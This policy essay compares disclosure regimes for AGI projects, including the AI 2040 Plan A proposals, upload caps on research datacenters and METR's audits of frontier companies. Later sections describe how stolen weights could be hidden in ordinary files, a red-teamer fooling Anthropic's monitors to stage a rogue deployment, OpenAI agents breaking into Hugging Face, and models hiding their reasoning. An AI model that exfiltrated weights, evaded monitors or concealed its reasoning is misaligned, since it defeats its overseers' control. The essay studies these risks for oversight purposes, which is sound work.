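# Transparency tradeoffs for AGI projects: who sees the algorithms, the datacenters and the training runs, and how soon

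## What an AI project can disclose, to whom, and how soon

An AGI project is an organisation trying to build AI that matches the best humans at all cognitive work. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China are examples. Such a project holds a great deal of information that outsiders would like to have, and the company mostly decides how much of it they get. American states have begun to decide some of this by law, and two governments could decide more by treaty.

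Deciding what to disclose is hard because information about how a company trains its models helps outsiders judge the risk and hold the company to account, but competitors can also use it to copy the company's methods. So can a covert project, which is AI development that someone hides from a regulator or from the other parties to an agreement.

A company or government can decide separately what to disclose about an AI project, to whom, and when. It can publish test results but keep its methods secret, share information with an auditor but not the public, or wait a year before making it public. Disputes over "openness" tend to treat these decisions as one.

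### What there is to disclose

Most of the dispute concerns algorithms and code. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI cheaper to train or more capable. RAND, an American research organisation, calls them algorithmic insights. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that companies have usually preferred to hide how they collect data and train their models.

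Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and explain it to someone outside the company, but the weights of a large model fill files far too big to memorise. A company that limits how much data leaves its network can therefore protect its weights, but this does very little to protect its algorithms.

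A project can also disclose what its datacenters are used for. A datacenter can use its compute (computing power, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations) to produce new models, run experiments, or answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference. An observer may want to know only which of these is happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasts and policy, made this distinction in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He would publish what happens in the datacenters that train frontier models and keep private what happens in those that serve customers.

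A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model's weights. A company can disclose a run's existence, size and purpose without disclosing the method, and can do so before the run begins. It can also separately disclose test results, which describe what a finished or half-finished model does. These results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test report can show that a model is good at breaking into computers without revealing how the company built it.

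The list of things worth disclosing is still growing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the US government how far they rely on AI to develop their next models. Outsiders could not learn this about the research process from the code or a test score.

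### Who might receive it

The nearest audience is the company's own staff outside the team that made a discovery. They are easy to overlook because telling them doesn't immediately disclose anything outside the company, but any of them can leave and take what they remember with them.

Auditors differ widely in how much they can see and who reads their reports, and one who sees a great deal can still report to nobody outside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, one of which, the SAFE AI Act, would make these evaluators government employees. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, six of the largest American companies promised to hire auditors. According to the law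 firm Baker Botts' summary, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a committee of each company's own board would review those auditors' reports.

The home government and the public are separate audiences, and in the United States the public has recently been told less of what the government learns about AI models. CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, examines models for dangerous capabilities. It used to publish its safety reports on certain systems but abruptly stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why, according to an Associated Press report carried in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The report contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, analyse the data and share it with everyone.

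Rival companies have the expertise to recognise a reckless experiment and a commercial reason to report one. But they are also best placed to profit from whatever a project discloses to them, and they share an interest in avoiding rules that would bind the whole industry. Disclosure to rival governments raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. An American company may not even know whether it can show a model to a foreign state. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the matters that the current US testing framework leaves unclear.

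A company can disclose information to an auditor without making it public, but anything it tells the public is also available to its rivals and to foreign intelligence services.

### How soon

Latency of disclosure is the time between an event inside a project and a given audience learning of it. It can be close to zero, as when an inspector watches a datacenter live, or it can be days or months. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject thinks some items, above all weights, should never be disclosed once models become powerful enough.

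Computer security has the longest experience with this choice. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can tell everyone everything immediately, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher instead tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a fix. Hall and colleagues report that security specialists now broadly prefer the coordinated process. The private notice protects users while the flaw is unfixed, and the later publication informs everyone else it affects and teaches other designers what to avoid.

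This precedent applies well to safety problems but rather badly to algorithms. A developer can fix a flaw during the delay, so publishing it afterward does little harm. No such fix can keep rivals from benefiting from a training method whenever they get it, and a delay helps only to the extent that the method becomes outdated in the meantime.

How soon a project must disclose something also depends on which event the deadline is counted from. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of the incident, and California already requires it within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A June 2026 executive order that gives federal agencies an early look at new models counts back from the launch instead, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes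 a review period of 30 days. The government may therefore learn of a model months after its training run began, and the company's own staff may have been using it all that time.

A company or legislature can decide what an AI project discloses, to whom and how soon largely independently of one another. Suppose a company starts a training run on 100,000 chips and, the same day, tells its government the start date, the number of chips and the amount of computation it expects to use. The government now knows that a very large run is under way and can send someone to count the chips, but it has learned nothing about the architecture, the data or the training method. An auditor might read the code two weeks later, the public might get test results when the product launches, and rivals might never get the method. These choices are not fully independent, because an inspector who wants to know more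 than the size of the run may have to look at things that reveal the method. How much an inspector can learn before that happens is an open technical question.

### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo leads, has made the fullest attempt to work through these choices for advanced AI. *AI 2040*, a long scenario it released in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls its preferred course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The summary of the interview with 80,000 Hours gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

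A supplement to the scenario raises the questions of who gets to see algorithmic secrets, who gets real-time access to the datacenters, and who learns about current experiments and training runs, and how soon. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice* treats the answer as central to the plan, since the participating countries would decide what to regulate by looking at one another's research.

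Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the setting. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and the size of the buildings that house them, and move them into licensed datacenters that each side's auditors may inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. A cheating government might hide the other 1.5 percent, but the group estimates that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to build anything decisive. Both figures are estimates for a treaty that does not exist. They matter for transparency because a covert project short of chips has more use for other people's algorithms.

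Any transparency regime in Plan A has to meet three baseline requirements.

The United States and China must be able to verify the slowdown without trusting each other, so each government needs to see how the other country's companies are using their compute.

Model weights must be secure even against the intelligence services of a major state. A leak would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. The group does not think either result would necessarily be fatal, but it expects weights to need this level of protection once AI systems are as capable as top human experts.

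The group thinks consumers must keep their access to frontier models, because using a model directly is perhaps the most important form of transparency. It thinks people learn much less from evaluation results and general descriptions of a model's behaviour.

Taken together, these requirements settle several questions before the argument over regimes begins. The rival government sees the use of compute, live or nearly so. No outsider gets the weights. The public gets to use the product. What they leave open is the research itself, the algorithms, code and experiments, and it is over these that the group's four candidate regimes differ:

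- Under total research transparency, projects publish almost all their research at once, while the weights and some of the data stay locked in the datacenter.
- Under filtered transparency, auditors see everything inside a security boundary, a physical and digital perimeter that information may cross only through controlled channels, and the public gets redacted reports.
- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay inside that boundary and may send nothing out, so that the algorithms do not leave.
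- Under a shutdown, governments ban large-scale AI research, and inspectors check that nobody is doing any.

Kokotajlo summarized the first regime in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* as transparency about "everything but the model weights". In the supplement's version, projects would also withhold significant fractions of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information. Filtered transparency comes close to full publication if auditors redact almost nothing, and close to algorithmic security if they redact nearly everything. The shutdown belongs to a different course, which the group calls Plan S.

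The table sets the four regimes beside American practice in early December 2026.

| Regime | Staff outside the research team | Auditors | US and Chinese governments | Rival companies and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The same record as the public | Live: they check that every research datacenter logs its work | Live, through auditors and monitoring devices | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments, almost at once; weights and some data never |
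| Filtered transparency | Reports, and whatever colleagues carry out in their heads | Live, from inside the boundary | Reports that both sides approve; no fixed schedule | Redacted reports; no fixed schedule |
| Algorithmic security | Nothing about methods | Live, but they may not leave or report details | Very little beyond their auditors' assurance | Use of the models; nothing about the research |
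| Shutdown | No large-scale research to see | Physical inspection of datacenters | Declarations of compute, and inspection results | Use of existing models |
| US practice, December 2026 | Whatever the company allows | External auditors, due by 31 December, whose reports go to the board | US: voluntary 30-day look before release; incidents to California within 15 days. China: no agreed access | Products, safety frameworks and model reports; methods only if the company chooses |

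Algorithmic security is in tension with the requirement that neither side should have to trust the other. The auditors inside can verify a great deal, but so little information gets out that their governments must take their word for it. The supplement itself describes the arrangement as handing off trust to the people inside.

Rival companies share a column with the public because none of these regimes gives them a separate channel. The supplement discusses an alternative that would, by showing the research to academics and competing companies without publishing it. Companies would then in effect audit each other. The supplement argues that this would be better than having governments rely on experts from the company they are regulating, but that governments would still have to choose the right experts.

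A project could also show all its research to a rival government and none to the public. One critic proposed this arrangement, nearly the reverse of total research transparency, in a discussion of the scenario on LessWrong, the forum where the AI Futures Project had posted its announcement. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Only people with a security clearance could learn advanced techniques, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Another participant pointed out that if someone then discovered a very efficient algorithm, it would be available to both governments, the two parties with the most hidden chips, and either could run it in secret.

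American practice, in the last row, is a patchwork. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) notes that the US has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, and bills that would require audits and testing before release had not passed by late November, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam). State law regulates more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, having them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to check it. Separately, after a White House meeting on 3 December, signatories of the federal accord agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration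 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the federal government can do with its early look at new models. Tech Times reported at the time of the June order that it gives the government no authority to block a launch. By October Conner was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the White House has not released the testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

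## The case for publishing nearly all research immediately

The AI Futures Project would replace this patchwork with something close to a single rule that everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, describes total research transparency in roughly those words on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She adds that anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers can run.

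The group wants outsiders to read a company's code and experiment on its unfinished models, but it also wants to keep those models' weights from a major state's intelligence services. These goals are hard to reconcile, so the group would store the weights where no human can read them, let outsiders read almost everything else, and limit how fast information can leave the building.

### How the datacenters and databases would work

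The design separates the computers that make models from the computers that run them for customers. Inference datacenters would run only models on an approved list. They would host consumer chatbots, the models that control robots, and nearly all AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Customers could send any request, but the datacenters would release only verified outputs of an approved model.

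Research datacenters would hold everything needed to produce new weights, including training runs and experiments. The group considers them much more dangerous, because a company could use one to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. The work done in these datacenters would become public.

Tech companies would still own and operate the research datacenters. Several companies' buildings would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to check that each company logs its activities. The auditors would mainly have to make sure that the logs are complete. Other people could then judge the research for themselves, whereas under filtered transparency the auditors would have to judge it for them.

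Each research datacenter would sort its information into three databases:

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, activations, some datasets and some hyperparameters | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including all code, prompts and chains of thought | Researchers inside the security boundary; everyone else by request |
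| Transparent public | A record of all information that enters or leaves the datacenter | Everyone |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs, hyperparameters are the settings that govern its training, and a chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The public database would also log what researchers do with the computers and what members of the public ask for. For example, if someone had an AI search the internal database and write a short report on one field of research, everyone could read the report.

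Suppose an engineer finds a change to the training code that gets the same result with 20 percent less compute. Her commands enter the public record as she works. The code goes into the transparent internal database, and the weights of her test model go into the opaque one, where even she can't read them. A university group notices the experiment and requests the code. As soon as the file leaves the datacenter, a copy appears in the public database, and her company's competitors can download it. The group expects this process to reveal almost all algorithms immediately.

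Outsiders would see much less of the training data. A member of the group wrote in the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), its answer to a critic at Google DeepMind, that most training data would sit in the opaque database, where only AIs could audit it fully. Outsiders could therefore learn how a company trains its model, but they would have to trust an AI's account of most of the data.

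Séb Krier, who leads policy development on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, objected that the group presents its plan as close to mandatory open source while calling for a ban on open weights. The group responded that people can audit code and data more easily than weights, which are for now "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". Weights are also easier to abuse, because someone who has them can train away a model's refusals with far less compute than it would take to build an unrestricted model from the published code.

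One commenter disagreed about auditing, writing that researchers have a fair number of techniques that need only the weights and far fewer that need only the code and data. Another pointed out that companies now train models more by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success, and that the code and data do not show what a model has learned this way. Total research transparency partly answers the objection, because outsiders could experiment on the models inside the datacenter. But nobody could look at the weights or activations directly, so researchers would have to rely on software to analyze them and return the results.

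### What a limit of one megabyte a second does

A research datacenter could send out only about 1 megabyte a second. A continuous auction would decide who uses this capacity, and the public would get a free copy of everything sent. The winning bidder would therefore pay to get a file out but would have no exclusive use of it. This is good for openness, but it also gives anyone who can wait a reason to let somebody else pay.

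The idea of limiting uploads is older than Plan A. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that capping the total data a company's servers can upload might stop an attacker from getting the weights out, even if the attacker completely controls those servers. Such a cap is also relatively simple to enforce. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, says in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and that Anthropic already uses such limits in its security measures.

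One megabyte a second comes to about 86 gigabytes a day. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would need the whole channel for about 23 days. The other sizes in this table are illustrative.

| What leaves the datacenter | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A code file | 100 kilobytes | A tenth of a second |
| A research paper with figures | 5 megabytes | 5 seconds |
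| A large collection of code | 500 megabytes | About 8 minutes |
| One trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | About 6 days |
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | About 23 days |
| Ten trillion parameters at two bytes each | 20 terabytes | About 8 months |

The cap does not stop algorithms from getting out. A megabyte of plain text is about 170,000 words, so a complete description of a training method could get out in well under a second.

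The cap only delays the theft of weights. Stealing them would take twenty-three days, which is short compared with the decade that Plan A is supposed to last, and a thief who accepted a slightly worse model could compress the weights and finish within a week. The public copy of all outgoing data therefore has to serve as a second defence. A thief who used the whole channel would have to outbid everyone else for weeks and leave 2 terabytes of unexplained data where anyone could examine it.

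A more careful thief would hide small pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking files. The AI Futures Project worries about this trick with the redacted reports of filtered transparency, but it could work here too. If the thief could use 1 percent of the channel without attracting attention, sending 2 terabytes would take more than six years. If the trick worked, though, the public database would contain the weights, and anyone who learned how to reassemble them could do so.

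Astral Codex Ten gives a much longer estimate, saying it would take decades to get the weights out over the network. Sending out a 2-terabyte model over 20 years would require about 3 kilobytes a second, or 0.3 percent of the proposed channel. That rate is plausible for a thief who has to stay hidden, but not for one who controls the connection. In the post, guards also search people for USB drives on their way in and out, since a network limit can't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

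The cap also leaves one large opening, because finished weights have to move from the research datacenters to the inference datacenters over a connection fast enough for such big files. The weights are then only as safe as the inference datacenters.

### Who could run experiments, and what customers could keep private

Anyone could buy compute inside a research datacenter and get the same access as the company's own researchers. A buyer could run experiments on a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training), watch the loss curve (a graph of how the model's errors fall as training continues), or ask an AI to carry out an analysis. The experiments would run inside the datacenter, so the buyer would never hold the weights.

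The right to buy compute does not help people who can't afford it. A small university department would have the same formal access as a large company but could run far fewer experiments. With immediate publication, however, it could read everyone else's results, which it mostly can't do today.

Customers who simply use a finished model would have more privacy, depending on what they use it for. The group divides inference into three tiers of risk:

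| Tier | Uses | Where the model runs | What happens to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | AI research itself | Research datacenters, on computers verified to do only inference | Prompts and chains of thought go into the transparent internal database |
| High risk | Building robots, AI chips or chipmaking equipment; research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference datacenters | The operator must log what the AI does |
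| Lower risk | Most chatbots and most work in fields such as medicine, law and architecture | Inference datacenters | The operator may keep no record if the model is behind the frontier |

Models in the extreme-risk tier would also operate under control protocols, safeguards designed to work even if the AI is acting against its operators. These models would run in the research datacenters, partly because they need direct access to the computers there. Lower-risk models would still refuse some requests, and software would screen for misuse.

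Guards would physically carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, to the research datacenters for safety researchers to study. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT, and the design mostly provides it. But a customer who wants the newest model could not count on the operator deleting everything, because the group would allow that only for older models.

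### Regulators and the experts they depend on

The group favors publishing so much mainly because it expects this to help governments make better decisions. Under Plan A, the United States and China would have to agree on difficult technical questions, such as which capabilities are too dangerous to develop yet and when some risk is worth accepting. They might have to decide whether to allow a new architecture that is easier to interpret but could speed up progress because it learns from less data. They would also have to judge which safety research is worth doing when it also makes models more capable.

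If today's level of secrecy continued, a small group of officials would make these decisions. The only technical experts with up-to-date information would work for the companies the officials were trying to regulate, and the officials could not show that information to anyone else. Even an honest employee would be giving advice that their employer's profits depended on.

Governments could weaken this conflict of interest by also consulting academics and rival companies, but they would still have to pick the right experts. Publication removes that need because it lets outsiders, such as a nonprofit or an engineer in a country with no large AI company, analyze the risks of a particular model or algorithm. Anyone who doubted an analysis could check it against the same evidence. Officials would still decide, but they could compare many analyses from people with different interests. Courts could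 also examine the evidence behind a regulator's decision for themselves.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and begin an urgent debate about whether the economic benefits justify the danger. Without publication, perhaps only the company and a few auditors would know about the discovery at this stage.

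Publication can start this debate but not settle it. Two governments could read the same logs and still disagree about whether to ban continual learning, especially if one has more to gain from it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the plan contains no procedure for governments to resolve such disagreements, short of destroying each other's computing power.

Cotra's argument in Planned Obsolescence is more practical and draws on months spent assessing risks at AI companies from the outside. The science of alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is so immature that outsiders often can't specify in advance what information they will need. If they can see everything, they don't have to specify it, and they can follow up on something unexpected and discuss it with anyone from the first day.

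She also thinks enforcement would become much easier, because outsiders could check whether a company is following a rule. Many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, since a model trained hard on its visible reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing. It is hard to define "too much" precisely in a rule. But if thousands of specialists could see the training, a vague principle might be enough, because someone would object when a company violated the spirit of it.

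The same applies to deliberate cheating. A company can learn what a small team of auditors usually looks at and plan around it, but it would have much more trouble predicting which analyses strangers around the world will run on its logs.

The argument is most convincing about conflicts of interest. It depends more on assumptions when it comes to attention, because someone with the right skills has to read the evidence a company publishes. A research datacenter would produce far more logs than people could read, so most outsiders would use AI to search them. For the best results, they would probably use models made by the companies they were examining. The group would presumably answer that many companies would have good models by then, and that people could compare the results.

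### More people working on alignment

The group also argues that publication would greatly increase the number of people who can do useful alignment research. Only a small fraction of those with the right expertise can currently work with the latest models and evidence, because the rest are at companies behind the frontier, nonprofits or universities. Many more of them could contribute if anyone could buy compute, experiment on the newest models and read others' results. Filtered transparency would also help, but less, since only the researchers inside the boundary would see everything.

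Some good researchers clearly lack access, but how much they would add depends on the stage of the plan. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, billions of AIs as able as the best human experts are working on alignment by the mid-2030s. A few thousand more people would then matter much less as extra labour, though they would still matter for checking whether the AIs' work is sound. Before then, while people still do most of the research, access would speed it up more.

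Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even a decade would probably be too short if human researchers did all the work. More access is therefore at most part of a solution, and it may help most by letting people get the first generation of AIs that do research right.

Equal access would also help people who want to make AI more capable. An outsider could buy compute to look for a more efficient training method, and their findings would then spread through the public record. The group relies on the American and Chinese governments to limit this kind of progress by regulation. It also expects companies to put less effort into finding new algorithms if they could not keep them secret.

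### Who supports the proposal

Cotra is among its strongest supporters outside the group, but she does not expect it to happen. In her post she calls total research transparency the "beating heart" of Plan A, but says it would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, which METR is already trying to develop. She believes such a system could achieve a lot, but anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems.

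Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he does not agree with everything in Plan A but loves its push for more transparency and wider access. Barak contrasts this with the idea that safety means locking down information and reserving the best models for companies, governments and selected partners. His support is notable because OpenAI would have to open its research under the plan. But he did not endorse publishing all of OpenAI's code, which goes further than wanting more transparency than exists now.

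Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. He co-wrote the scenario, so his comment is more an explanation of the proposal than independent support for it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, welcomed the plan's friendliness to open source. According to Mowshowitz, however, Buterin is very unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon and would side with the plan's opponents if he were confident that AI would remain an ordinary technology.

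### Companies' property and governments' refusal

A company's unpublished algorithms are often its main advantage over competitors, and publication would destroy most of that advantage. Krier argues that the plan would weaken property rights and deliberately undermine commercial incentives. He expects companies would invest less in making discoveries if they had to disclose them. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, thinks society should not make big sacrifices of property rights without an extremely clear picture of the risks and the solutions.

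In its response to Krier, the AI Futures Project agrees that total research transparency and the slowdown would dramatically reduce AI companies' profits in the short run and give them less reason to develop new algorithms. It calls this weaker incentive "a feature, not a bug". Nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm, and it is hard to keep one from reaching covert projects, so the group would like companies to discover fewer of them.

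The companies would still have their datacenters, their customers, their weights and much of their data, and the group still expects them to be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI. Krier, citing the research organisation Epoch, says that algorithmic improvements have become less important relative to compute since about 2018, and argues that the public would therefore gain little from seeing the algorithms. But if the trend is real, the companies would also lose less by publishing them.

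The response addresses incentives better than property. The group does not discuss whether governments would pay companies for what they took, or what would happen to investors who had bought shares expecting the methods to stay secret. Its deeper argument is that a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so profits would soon fall to zero anyway. If true, that is a good reason to give up intellectual property, but it will not persuade an investor who considers superintelligence unlikely. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose anything like Plan A.

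The group predicts that much of the American executive branch would dislike the proposal, since governments rarely give rivals information they could use against them. Krier doubts that China would go along, and he ridicules the idea that the Chinese public would get to see what regulators are doing and why. The group replies that China is losing the race and will see this more clearly as American models improve. That reply explains why China might want a slowdown and access to American algorithms, but not why its government would let its own citizens examine its decisions.

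A government that was unsure might also hesitate because publication is permanent. If it begins with filtered transparency, it can publish more later, but it can't take back an algorithm it has released. One reader of the scenario's announcement argued for reversible policies because so much is uncertain. The group itself uses the permanence of algorithms as a reason to discover fewer of them, and it is also a reason not to publish them. The group recommends publication anyway because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

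The group does not insist on full publication. A commenter under the response to Krier wrote that companies' financial incentives and states' strategic incentives made total research transparency implausible. A member of the group answered that it is the best option and could be viable if enough people push for it, but that it is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's description of it as the plan's beating heart, although both can be partly right. Two governments could verify a slowdown by watching each other's compute without publishing anything. But they would then have far fewer experts to help them decide what to ban, which is the situation the group most wants to avoid.

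The group puts the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. That presumably includes versions with more secrecy, so the odds of full publication are lower.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China make a deal. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies called for the government to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had called it reasonable. But the petition concerned the pace of development, so a company could support it without publishing any of its research.

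## The case for full access limited to auditors

A few trusted people could examine everything an AI company does and tell the public what they conclude, while the company's methods stay secret. Supporters of this arrangement agree with advocates of publication that someone outside the company has to check its claims against the original evidence. But they think a few skilled people can do this without exposing the training code to competitors or covert projects.

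Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the company's policy of giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but it says some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

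Auditors can also learn things that nobody could find in a public log, because they can ask an engineer why she ran or abandoned an experiment. Companies may be more candid with auditors than with the public. The AI Futures Project prefers publication but concedes that a company forced to publish everything might avoid research that makes it look bad, such as tests of how its models misbehave. The company would have less to fear if only auditors and a few others saw the results. A company can also let auditors in without waiting for a treaty or a law, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do.

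### Three ways out of the building

Filtered transparency is the AI Futures Project's version of this position. American and Chinese auditors would work alongside the researchers inside the security boundary, with enough access to verify the slowdown agreement and judge whether the research is safe. The boundary would let any information in but restrict what could leave.

Finished weights would go to the inference datacenters, as they would under total research transparency. The auditors would send out reports on the newest models' capabilities and safety-relevant design features. Both governments would have to approve these reports, and the public might get a redacted version. Researchers would also come and go, and the group expects most algorithm leaks to come from what researchers remember.

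How much the public learns depends on how heavily the reports are redacted. If an engineer finds a way to train the same model with 20 percent less compute, a lightly redacted report might describe her method well enough for a competitor to copy it, which is close to publishing it. With more redaction, people might learn that the company had cut its training compute by a fifth and that the auditors considered the method safe. With the heaviest redaction, people might learn only that the company had kept to the agreement. The middle version would show people how fast AI is advancing, but a scientist who doubted that the method was safe couldn't test it.

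Heavy redaction does little to stop engineers from taking what they know to another job. Competitors might therefore learn a method while the public still knows nothing about it. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping engineers, as well as information, inside the project.

Companies would also have a stronger incentive to develop secret methods than if they had to publish them. The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. A company that developed neuralese under filtered transparency could keep the advantage, and would have a reason to convince the auditors that it is less dangerous than it sounds.

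The group mainly objects that the few people with access would have to find every flawed assumption in every safety case. Nobody has tried the full arrangement, but METR has done several audits that resemble parts of it.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after assessing the risk of people losing control of AI systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the negotiations, each company gave METR technical access to its models and nonpublic information about what they could do, how they behaved and how the company controlled them. METR also wrote a private report for each company.

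According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this access included the companies' most capable internal models. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges and studied incidents the companies had reported to it privately. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

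METR expected companies to be able to monitor their models' reasoning, partly because secret information about the architectures led it to conclude that the best models couldn't reason at length without writing out a chain of thought. Anyone checking that conclusion would need to know about the architectures too. METR also had some evidence of its own from testing the models on four benchmarks without letting them reason first. However, Cotra's account in Planned Obsolescence cites statements by the four companies as evidence that the models don't use neuralese.

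Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, describes how hard it was to get information. METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk before it knew the facts, then write questions to get the facts the argument needed. Each question had to be obviously connected to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR could ask whether a model used neuralese, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have suggested better questions.

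METR's contacts at each company sent the answers up the management chain for review by lawyers and communications staff, and METR then received a formal response. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

The companies could also redact anything they had shared, at their discretion. For months, until they had finished, only a very small group inside METR could see and discuss all the material. When a wider circle joined the discussion, its members raised many considerations and ways of framing the problem that the small group had not thought of. This is direct evidence for the AI Futures Project's objection, because METR's researchers specialize in this subject and the small group still missed things that their peers noticed.

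For one part of the project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks with access to internal systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR found that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models, because they write out much of their thinking where monitors can read it.

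A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because a company can't report a weakness it doesn't know about. But the secrecy was even stricter than in the rest of the project. The researcher was the only person at METR who could know how the exercise was going, and Cotra writes that he kept a poker face in meetings with his own manager for all three weeks. His manager therefore couldn't suggest another approach or notice a mistake in time to correct it.

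### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next large audit followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail.

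Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreement allowed them to study seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test's design contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

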